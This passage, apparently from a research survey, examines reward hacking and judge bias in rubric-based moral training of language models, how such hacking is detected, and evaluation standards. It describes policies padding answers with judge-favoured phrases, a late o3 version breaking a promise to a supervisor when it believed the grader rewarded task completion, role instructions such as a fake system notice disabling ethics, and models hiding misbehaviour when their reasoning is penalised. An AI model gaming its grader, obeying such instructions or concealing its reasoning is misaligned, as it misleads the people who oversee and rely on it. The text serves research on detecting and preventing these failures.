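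A bias's exploitability is how fast the behaviour spreads after the policy discovers it. This seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce the feature. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in 100% of trials for specific words and 66% for the format. "Feel free" spread from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps, whereas the format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

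A smaller keyword bonus delayed hacking but did not prevent it. For "feel free", hacking began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, step 91 with 0.5 and step 133 with 0.3.

Changing the rubric would do little about such a bias either. Wang and colleagues cite a proposed remedy called rubric dropout. In neural networks, dropout switches off random parts during training so that the network does not come to depend on any of them. The rubric equivalent would be to grade each answer on a random selection of the criteria. That might keep a policy from concentrating on a few easy criteria, but a judge biased towards the word "empower" would reward it whichever criteria were used. Dropout also could not penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

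### Biases that judges already have

Judges have unintended biases. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two texts, each labeled with a claimed date or source. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled as from 2025 and the second as from 1950, but 42% when the researchers swapped the labels. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed that answer to an expert and the second to an unknown source, but 44% when these labels were swapped. Gemini was usually less sensitive to the labels. Neither model mentioned them in its explanations, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the bias.

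*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reviews evidence that judges score eloquent answers above more accurate ones and mark down expressions of uncertainty where people do not. The second bias could be particularly harmful in moral training, because a policy would learn to sound certain about hard dilemmas, where admitting doubt is often a sign of good reasoning. The moral judge in the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues favoured "must" and "should", which fits this concern.

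As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues had the judge record evidence for each criterion, with quotations from the source, before it gave any scores. The judge could not edit these notes later and had to base its scores on them alone. The researchers report that this made its rankings and explanations of text summaries much less sensitive to misleading labels. A moral judge could likewise quote the sentence that meets each criterion before crediting it, and in Answer Q it would find only a list of terms to quote.

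None of these tests trained a policy against the judge, and the researchers supplied the labels. A policy might still learn to include its own labels in its answers, for example by opening with "As a military ethicist".

### Noticing the problem during training

Since no remedy removes hacking entirely, developers also need to know when to stop. A panel of three leading models is expensive to run at every check, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure that needs no judge at all, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then calculate how probable the policy considers those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

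gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary behaviour gets closer to its behaviour when it is given the criteria.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when the panel's reward had peaked. In the medical runs, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's reward, while stopping at the training reward's peak would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

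The gap can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete. If a policy pads its answers when it sees a moral rubric, the gap will close as the policy learns to pad them without seeing the rubric.

Wang and colleagues instead built an agent that reads the training logs, including the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often that feature appears and looks for the step where it began to spread. Over the six runs with hacking, its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average, and each run cost about five cents to analyze. It placed the start of the "empower" habit at step 132, against a reference onset of 116. A simpler monitor, which examined a few answers at a time and didn't compare stages of training, failed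 to detect the hacking in all three medical runs. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only when thousands of answers end that way.

All six runs contained hacking, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Moral training could produce many false alarms, because a policy that learns to reason about duties will use new words for good reasons. The agent would probably have noticed the rise of "must" and "should" in the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, but the designers would still have had to read the arguments to decide whether the arguments had improved.

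## Does a higher moral score mean better conduct?

A policy that learns to write better moral arguments doesn't necessarily make better decisions, and a judge that grades only the arguments can't show whether it does. Arth Singh trained policies on moral rewards in a game and then tested their choices in unrelated stories (*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, September 2026).

### Moral choices under pressure

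Singh had three models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a partner that copied their previous move. The models were Google's Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters (27B) and with 9 billion (9B), and Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. One version of each model learned from the game's points alone. Two other versions also received a moral reward. One was rewarded for its actions, much as in Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, and the other for its written reasoning, which a judge scored from 0 to 4.

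The test had 30 short stories about topics like corruption, loyalty and whistleblowing. In one, a poor family cannot pay for their sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. The policy chose among four actions, each rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. Its score was the average rating, so lower is better.

Singh then repeated the stories with role instructions that push against ethics. There were five kinds:

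- an argument that practical results matter more than principles
- an expert's claim that moral reasoning is a mistake
- a ruthless fictional character to play
- a claim that the seemingly immoral choice is the truly moral one
- a fake system notice that switches ethics off

An attacker could hide such instructions in a document that the policy reads while doing a task.

Without these instructions, every version scored between 0.032 and 0.086, which left little room for improvement. Differences between the versions appeared when the instructions put them under pressure. The table shows how much the score rose on average across the five kinds of instruction, so a larger number means that conduct worsened more.

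| Reward in training | Gemma 27B | Gemma 9B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.046 |
| Game points only | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.071 |
| Points and action-level reward | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Points and reasoning score | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.027 |

In the 27B model, both moral rewards removed about four fifths of the worsening, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap those of the other two versions. Playing for points alone barely helped, so practice at the game does not explain the improvement. Scoring the reasoning worked no better than scoring the moves. The evidence from the smaller models is weaker, and for Llama all the intervals overlap.

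### Better choices, worse verdicts

The same training made the 27B model worse at judging right and wrong. Singh tested it on 200 questions from the commonsense and deontology parts of ETHICS, and accuracy fell from 78.0% to 66.5% with either moral reward. Nearly all the answers were readable, so the drop came from changed verdicts. The untrained model also gave more correct verdicts than the morally trained ones under each of the five kinds of role instruction.

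The policy therefore became more ethical by one test and less ethical by the other. In the stories, the model chooses what to do, while in ETHICS it judges whether an act is wrong or an excuse is reasonable. Singh does not report whether the extra errors came from condemning harmless acts or from approving harmful ones. A policy that had only become stricter would condemn more harmless acts, and it might also choose more cautiously in the stories. The loss of accuracy is not inevitable, since the 9B model's accuracy rose from 81.0% to about 83%.

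Neither test measures conduct perfectly. The ratings in the stories came from a single research group, which did not formally measure how well its raters agreed. Choosing an option in a story is closer to acting than grading an essay is, but it is not the same as acting.

### What the random reward rules out

The 27B result could have causes unrelated to morality. PPO might make a model harder to sway regardless of the reward, or the model might learn to ignore role instructions just by being exposed to them during training. Singh tested both possibilities in a larger experiment with 205 stories and five training runs for each kind of reward.

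Singh placed a role instruction before the prompt in a quarter of the training episodes. In the control runs, Singh replaced the judge's score with a random number between 0 and 4. Only some of these control runs included the role instructions.

| Training | Score without pressure | Average worsening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random reward, no role instructions | 0.058 | 0.177 |
| Random reward, with role instructions | 0.062 | 0.168 |
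| Action-level reward, with role instructions | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Reasoning score, with role instructions | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The random reward gave no measurable protection, even when the policy had seen role instructions in training. Exposure to those instructions and PPO therefore cannot explain the improvement by themselves, and something in the judge's scores must have contributed to it.

The moral part of the score may not have caused this effect, however, since the score also depended on how well the policy reasoned. A judge that rewarded clear, relevant reasoning about any subject might have had the same effect, and Singh acknowledges that this control is missing.

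In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations. These conversations made up only 5% of the training data, yet the model beat an equally trained baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations. As a control, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. Across ten representative evaluations, rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven, while rewarding helpfulness produced no significant gains.

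Their trained policy also resisted harmful role instructions better. When the models were instructed to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained policy's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that further work is needed to isolate the cause. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an independent replication, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on others.

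The action-level reward in Singh's experiment came into play in only 10 of 3,040 recorded games or moves, because the 27B model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training. The reward still cut the worsening from 0.175 to 0.045. Singh suggests that rare rewards can steer training if they consistently push in the same direction.

That may be right, but the two moral rewards also had very similar side effects. Both lowered accuracy on ETHICS by about 11 points and changed the model's internal representations by almost the same amount. Since one reward scored every answer and the other almost none, these effects may have had some other cause in common. Training with a random reward that is given as rarely as the action-level one would help test this.

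Singh also reproduced much of the protection without any training. At one layer of the network, Singh calculated the average difference between the trained and untrained models' activations under pressure, then added this difference to the untrained model as it ran. The worsening fell from 0.173 to 0.054, which is 83% of the reduction that training achieved:

(0.173 − 0.054) / (0.173 − 0.030) = 0.83

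If one fixed adjustment can do this much, moral training may mainly have taught the policy to ignore hostile role instructions. That would be useful, but a smaller achievement than learning to weigh moral considerations well.

### The role that still works

Fictional role-play still worked against the trained policies. In the larger experiment, the policy trained on reasoning scores rose from 0.045 without pressure to 0.167 when told to play a ruthless character, while the untrained model reached 0.280. For the 9B model in the smaller experiment, moral training gave no protection against this role-play.

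In the story about the medicine, the trained policy normally appealed to compassion and sold the medicine to the family, even at a loss. While playing the character, it wrote "Mercy invites ruin" and served the wealthy customer instead. Its arguments were fluent in both cases.

Famous characters had much more influence than unnamed ones. In the experiment with 30 stories, where training had included no role instructions, an unnamed character left the 27B policy's score at 0.045, while two well-known characters raised it to 0.125 and 0.175. The model has presumably read a lot about them, which gives it a detailed pattern to follow. Adding a safety instruction before the role reduced the 27B versions' fiction scores by only 1% to 14%.

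When the policy controls real medicine or money, customers get the same treatment whether or not it is playing a part, so it matters little that an actor who plays a villain has not become one. That defense of the policy is fair for a conversation that everyone understands as fiction.

### Saying and doing

Singh proposes that rewarding reasoning can make a model's actions diverge from what it says, especially in small models. When the judge gives nearly every answer the same score, the reward provides almost no guidance about how to act, and Singh writes that the model then "learns to say ethically-reasoned things rather than do them".

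The argument is based on four models. The middle column shows how much the judge's scores varied over training. The last column shows the average worsening under the reasoning score minus the average worsening under the action-level reward, so a positive number means that rewarding reasoning gave less protection.

| Model | Standard deviation of the reasoning reward | Difference in worsening |
|---|---|---|
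| Gemma 2B | 0.01 | +0.020 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.04 | +0.015 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.05 | −0.001 |
| Llama 8B | 0.03 | −0.016 |

Within the Gemma family, the disadvantage of rewarding reasoning is smaller where the scores vary more. But three models are too few to establish a trend, particularly since they also differ in size. The intervals are also wide. At 9B, the two averages differ by 0.015, and each is uncertain by more than 0.05.

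Llama doesn't fit the pattern well. Its reward varied more than the 2B model's and less than the 9B model's, so if the trend held, its difference should fall between +0.015 and +0.020, but it was −0.016. Singh considers Llama's result consistent with the trend but too uncertain to confirm it.

It is also unclear where the 2B model's reasoning score came from, because Singh credits the 2B figures to Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi but describes their reward as action-level.

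Even if the figures are correct, they support only half of the explanation. A nearly constant score cannot train a policy how to act, but it cannot train it to use moral language either, because an answer full of moral terms scores no higher than one without them. More likely, the 2B model wrote in acceptable moral terms from the start. Its average reasoning reward, 0.56, was the highest of the four. Training would then not have caused the gap between its high score and its mediocre conduct.

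The gap could be more serious where scores do vary. A policy could learn to write at length, hedge or name ethical theories because the judge scores these features highly, while making the same choices as before. Singh's judge partly guards against this by checking that the reasoning supports the action. It would mark down Answer R, which recites deontological terms but ends with killing the wounded soldier. But the judge made this check only in the game, so a policy could act in line with its reasoning there and behave differently elsewhere.

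Nobody had compared this judge's ratings with people's, so a policy that scored high but behaved badly may not have reasoned well either.

### Adopting values or pleasing the grader?

A policy may choose well because training has given it the values its reward represents, or because it has learned to predict what its grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards good choices, both kinds of policy behave identically, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

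*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a way to tell the difference. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward by skipping difficult software tests out of habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well while its grader rewards good behaviour.

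The method changes a model's beliefs about the grader and measures whether its behaviour follows. The researchers fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents report that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

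gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it) − (rate when the grader opposes it)

The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. If they described only the grader's preferences, a model trying to help users might infer that users wanted the same thing and change its behaviour for their sake. The researchers also avoid stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test.

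In one evaluation, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needs the tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
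|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents said that graders reward honesty, the late version had a 9% rate of broken promises, the lowest in the table. It would look very honest to anyone who tested it only in that condition, but its honesty depended on what the documents said graders reward.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. In another check, a model that had learned to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points on a choice of coding style, compared with 33 for the original model.

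Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 results also varied between tasks.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of the same process, leads to a similar hypothesis.

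Suppose a policy trains for 1,000 steps, divided equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn rewards in 100 steps. Guessing what the grader wants can earn rewards in all 1,000, so training has ten times as many chances to reinforce it.

Neither the o3 experiment nor the framework concerns moral rewards in particular. Designers would normally add more varied dilemmas to stop a policy from learning a narrow shortcut, such as always choosing the second option. If the prediction holds for moral rewards, the extra variety could make guessing what the grader will reward more worthwhile.

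The method could be applied to a morally trained policy with little change. One copy would read that graders prefer arguments from duty while the developers prefer arguments from consequences, and the other would read the reverse. Both would answer the dilemma about the wounded soldier. If each copy argued the way it had read that graders prefer, the policy would be following the graders rather than a moral framework of its own.

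### Do the stated reasons drive the decision?

Reasoning-level rewards are most useful if the reasons a policy writes affect what it does, but evidence from outside moral training gives reason to doubt that they do. Højmark and colleagues report that a model's written reasoning often does not correspond clearly to its final action. In their tests for reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader. The written reasoning was still of some use, since in the test with the promise the model often stated openly why it chose as it did.

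Correcting the reasoning directly can backfire, because penalising a model for what it writes can teach it to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

There is evidence that moral considerations in the prompt affect models' moral decisions. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine language models play the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, first in neutral terms and then as business stories. In one story, two companies can gain customers by training their models on data that violates users' privacy. Cooperation is always the ethical choice, but it costs the player money.

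Every model cooperated more in the moral stories than in the neutral games. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, while Qwen-3-235B's rose only from 0% to 7.9%. Longer reasoning did not guarantee better conduct. The three models designed to reason at length before answering cooperated 7.9%, 15.3% and 46.9% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, cooperated 76.3% of the time.

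These results show that moral context can change a decision, but they don't show that the written argument causes the change. A model might react to the words "privacy-violating" and then write reasons for a choice it was already going to make. The same question remains open for Singh's story about the medicine, where the role instruction changed both the argument and the choice. Either the new argument led to the new choice, or the instruction produced each separately.

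Researchers could test whether a policy's written reasoning affects its decision by changing the reasoning while keeping the prompt the same. They would stop the policy after it argued for sparing the wounded soldier, replace the argument with one for killing him, and let the policy finish its answer. If it still refused to kill him, the written argument would have had little influence on that decision. If it switched, the argument could at least affect the choice. Ideally, the replacement arguments would come from the policy's own answers to the same dilemma, since a model might respond unusually to text it would never have written. Nobody seems to have published this test on a policy trained with a moral reward.

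## Against what standard can a moral evaluator be checked?

Even a policy that acts on the reasons it writes will improve only if its evaluator can tell good reasons from bad ones. Researchers usually check an evaluator by comparing its scores with those of people or of a stronger model. If the scores mostly match, they conclude that the evaluator is fit to train a policy. That conclusion needs four premises:

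- The people, or the stronger model, can tell good moral reasoning from bad.
- The evaluator gives nearly the same scores as they do on a sample of answers.
- It agrees with them because it responds to the same features of the answers.
- The answers that the policy writes during training resemble the sample.

The last premise failed in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, where the weak judge gave more undeserved credit as training went on.

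The assumption that human ratings are a valid standard is also doubtful. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that comparing a judge with human ratings tests convergent validity, which is whether a new measure correlates with an established measure of the same thing. This works only if the established measure is itself valid. They point out that studies of human ratings often define their criteria vaguely or not at all, so each annotator interprets the task differently. Three papers that tested judges on the same set of summaries each gave a different instruction for scoring fluency, which is surely easier to define than good reasoning.

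A high correlation with human ratings can also mislead. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how two ChatGPT models rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Their ratings correlated highly with the averages of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. Some such differences would not affect GRPO. For example, if an evaluator doubled every human rating, the advantages would stay the same. A larger problem is that the correlation covers very different situations, while GRPO compares answers to one prompt. An evaluator could reliably rate theft below charity and still be unable to rank four arguments about the same wounded soldier.

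### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models that reach the same verdict also give the same reasons. Three people and seven language models judged each of 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. In the parts on commonsense morality, deontology and justice, they also chose their reasons from fixed lists.

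The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority's verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items, about the same as the rate at which people agreed with one another (88.1%). On verdicts alone, then, the models look like dependable evaluators.

In one item, somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The reply is "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

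These reasons could lead to different verdicts if the reply were "No because I borrowed this car." Borrowing a car is innocent, but like stealing one, it has nothing to do with the toll. An evaluator that checks for relevance would reject this excuse too, whereas one that checks for wrongdoing might accept it.

The toll booth was typical of the deontology part. People chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9% of the time), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. People also cited promise-keeping there more than any other principle, but the models cited it much less often.

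For lists that allowed several principles, Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides chose by the number that at least one side chose. If a person marks harm and promise-keeping and a model marks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. The other two rows of the table show how often a pair chose the same single reason.

| Reasons | Between people | Between leading models | Between people and models |
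|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles, overlap | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Deontology principles, overlap | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Deontology main reason, agreement | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Justice reason, agreement | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

Ordinary human disagreement partly explains the low figures in the last column. On deontology principles, two people overlap only slightly more than a person and a model do. The last column also includes four weaker open models. The shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence of a real difference, because it goes in one direction. But there were only five annotators, with a broadly Central European background, and another group might have read the categories differently.

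The leading models agreed with one another more than the people did, on both verdicts (91.2%) and reasons. This is a problem for anyone who checks a small judge model against a stronger model. If both tend to condemn the stolen car instead of asking about the toll, that shared tendency raises their agreement.

### Weak reasoning or narrow rubrics?

Grading against criteria written by experts should help assess a model's reasons, and models have looked mediocre by that standard. Thirteen models scored between 63 and 75 out of 100 on the public dilemmas of *MoReBench*. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that much of the shortfall comes from the task and the rubrics.

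Models and experts each wrote a rubric for a dilemma. A judge then checked how much of the expert rubric's content appeared in the model's.

| Model | Expert content in the model's rubric | Score of its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

When an expert and a model wrote criteria that made much the same point, answers met the expert's version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4%. The expert's version often included an extra condition. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the 11,450 criteria broke MoReBench's rule that most good answers should meet each criterion. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the 13 models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

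There is a good case for the models. A thoughtful adviser selects what matters most, so an answer can be excellent without containing every point on one expert's list. When asked for the full list, the models could produce most of it. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the experts, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 criteria that only models had written and 2,542 that only experts had. But about 80% of that surplus concerned practical wisdom, framing and admitting uncertainty, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some of it may not count as moral considerations. The models and experts were nearly level on criteria about consequences.

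Sceptics can reply that listing considerations is the easy part. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into noticing relevant features, weighting them, linking them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgment and recognising missing information. Writing a rubric mainly tests noticing, and a model with three billion parameters wrote rubrics nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the rewritten rubrics, the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either the small model reasons about as well as the large one, or the new rubrics cannot detect the difference. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped to set the standard they were graded against.

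Zhu and Lazar have shown that a score of 70 is poor evidence of bad moral reasoning, but a score of 89 is not yet good evidence of sound moral reasoning. They acknowledge that nobody can identify a human-level score without human answers to the same dilemmas.

A reward also has to distinguish between answers to the same dilemma. A narrow rubric does this partly by checking whether an answer makes a point the way one expert would. If a general rubric gives every answer about 90%, GRPO will magnify the small differences that remain, including those caused by the judge's mistakes.

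### Acceptable answers and moral competence

A 2026 roadmap in *Nature* by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of co-author and philosopher Joshua May's university, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them based on morally relevant considerations. Some philosophers define competence more strictly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it.

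The roadmap calls for questions that models have not seen before, in varied wordings and formats. Testers would also change one detail at a time. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but a competent model should recognize that it isn't wrong if the lie protects a surprise party. Its judgment should stay the same whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

Designers could turn such pairs into a reward. For the wounded soldier, the policy would earn points if its choice stayed the same when the soldier's name changed, and more points if its choice changed when the soldier was holding a live grenade. But somebody has to decide which details matter, and some of those decisions, such as whether it matters that the soldier shot prisoners last week, are themselves moral disputes. Training on the pairs would also make them unreliable as a test, because the policy could learn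 which kinds of detail the designers vary, so the designers would need to keep some kinds out of training.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoid most of these disputes by testing only whether a model's choices are coherent. They gave nine models three simulated jobs. In one, a finance company's assistant has to choose between answering a customer's question about data policies and sending a link, as the company prefers. Each scenario came in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and each model faced every combination 100 times. Four scores measure coherence:

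- **Stability:** how little the choices depend on the wording.
- **Monotonicity:** whether the choices move in one direction as the stakes rise. If a model acts in 10%, 30%, 50%, 40% and 60% of runs, the net change is 50 points and the total movement is 70, so the score is 50/70 = 0.71 before a correction for noise.
- **Decisiveness:** 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels, where p is the share of runs in which the model acts. A model that acts half the time scores 0, and one that acts 90% of the time scores 0.64.
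- **Pareto viability:** 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices in versions of the scenario where everyone affected wants the same option and the authorities permit it.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of its four parts, so a zero on any part makes the total zero. The models averaged between 0.53 and 0.75. Rewording a scenario without changing any morally relevant detail shifted one model's rate of acting by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case.

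*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for a different task. Adding irrelevant noise to scenarios changed how many moral features eight models listed, but barely changed the content of the lists. Both findings can be true, since a model may list the same considerations each time and still reach a different judgment.

Coherence would make a poor reward. In the finance scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details and Kimi K2.6 usually held them back, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. The score is deliberately neutral between the two principles, so using it as a reward would not favour either. A policy that never acts gets full marks for the first three scores, but its total is 0 because it is right in only half of the clear cases. If it learns a single exception, to act when everybody wants it to, its total rises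 to 1. A policy that always acts unless everybody objects also gets 1. Libert and colleagues foresee that training could produce such rigid rules with exceptions, and recommend their scores as a check on models, not as a reward.

### Majority opinion

Designers who want to reward moral content need a standard for it, and the most common one is majority opinion. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. Agreement is easy to measure, and this standard works well for cases like those in ETHICS, on which nearly everybody agrees.

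A majority label hides the minority's view, and sometimes how large the minority is. Suppose 60% of people think an act is wrong. A panel of three will have a majority for "wrong" only about 65% of the time, since 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Another panel could easily produce the opposite label, but a policy that gets a reward of 1 for matching the label is trained as if the label were a fact. The policy learns to predict the usual verdict, which is what critics of Delphi objected to. Rewarding the policy in proportion to the share of people who agree would reflect how large the minority is, but not why it disagrees.

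Designers can also ask people which moral advice is better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. The raters found GPT-4's evaluations more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than those of university students. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports a tougher comparison, in which 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral and correct than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the newspaper's Ethicist column. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a crowd worker who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah has thought about at length.

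### Do people rate the advice or the writing?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes that perceived superiority to style. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the difference in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Ratings of usefulness then did not differ significantly. When readers saw both pieces of advice without names, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. A small panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, which is compatible with chance. Style therefore cannot easily explain the whole result, but Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the substance of the advice from its fluency.

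In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) directly changed the style of justifications written by older GPT-3.5 models. In dilemmas such as pushing one person off a bridge to save five, people agreed more with the models' justifications than with human ones. This preference disappeared after another model shortened one set of the GPT-3.5 justifications and added typing errors. This suggests that style affected agreement, but length and errors did not predict which justifications people agreed with, and shortening a text can also remove arguments.

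The same text can also get a different rating depending on who the rater thinks wrote it. People in the same study agreed less with justifications they thought came from AI, regardless of who had written them. In a larger experiment by Meincke and colleagues, readers chose the AI's advice 53.7% of the time without authorship labels and 46.8% with them.

A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to reward presentation as well as substance. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants judged AI advisers to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but also more sycophantic. The advice did not change how participants donated. If people trust an adviser that flatters them, a reward for seeming trustworthy could teach a policy to flatter.

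### Expert judgment

Experts can catch problems that most raters would overlook, such as an argument about the soldier that confuses killing with letting die. Their assessments make the quality of the reasoning measurable but hide disagreement among the experts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts. It needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could only approximate the one who had trained it. A MoReBench rubric likewise starts from one writer's view of a dilemma.

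Averaging several experts' scores creates a different problem, because it can favour an answer that none of them thinks is best. Suppose one expert gives 9 marks to sparing the soldier and 3 to killing him, another reverses those scores, and both give 7 to an answer that avoids choosing. The average rewards are 6, 6 and 7, and the advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so the policy learns to avoid choosing. Keeping the scores separate would preserve the disagreement, but designers would then have to decide which expert each policy should follow.

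### Fidelity to a stated framework

Designers can instead state a moral framework and check whether the evaluator rewards reasoning that follows it. This measures something narrower than whether an answer is morally right, but people who disagree about what is right can agree on the check. For example, a philosopher who rejects deontology can still recognise that one answer argues from duty and another does not.

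Applying a principle is also a separate skill from sharing people's values. RIET Lab built a small benchmark for this skill and tested twelve leading models. Follow-up experiments suggested that the low scores were largely due to the output format and the framing of the task, so researchers need to test an evaluator in several formats before concluding that it applies principles poorly.

This standard hides the disagreement of everyone who would have chosen another framework. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning disagreements and possible harms into a principle, label or score. Compression makes training possible, but the important choices happen before training starts. People who share a framework can also disagree, and some utilitarians would spare the soldier. If the label for utilitarianism is to kill, the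 policy loses reward for arguing that the soldier should be spared, and it learns the labeller's version of utilitarianism.

To test whether an evaluator has the same fault, designers could ask several utilitarians to write their best arguments for each option, and have other utilitarians rank them without seeing the label. An evaluator faithful to the framework should give high scores to the good arguments on both sides. If it gives high scores only to arguments for killing, its scores depend on the verdict rather than the reasoning.
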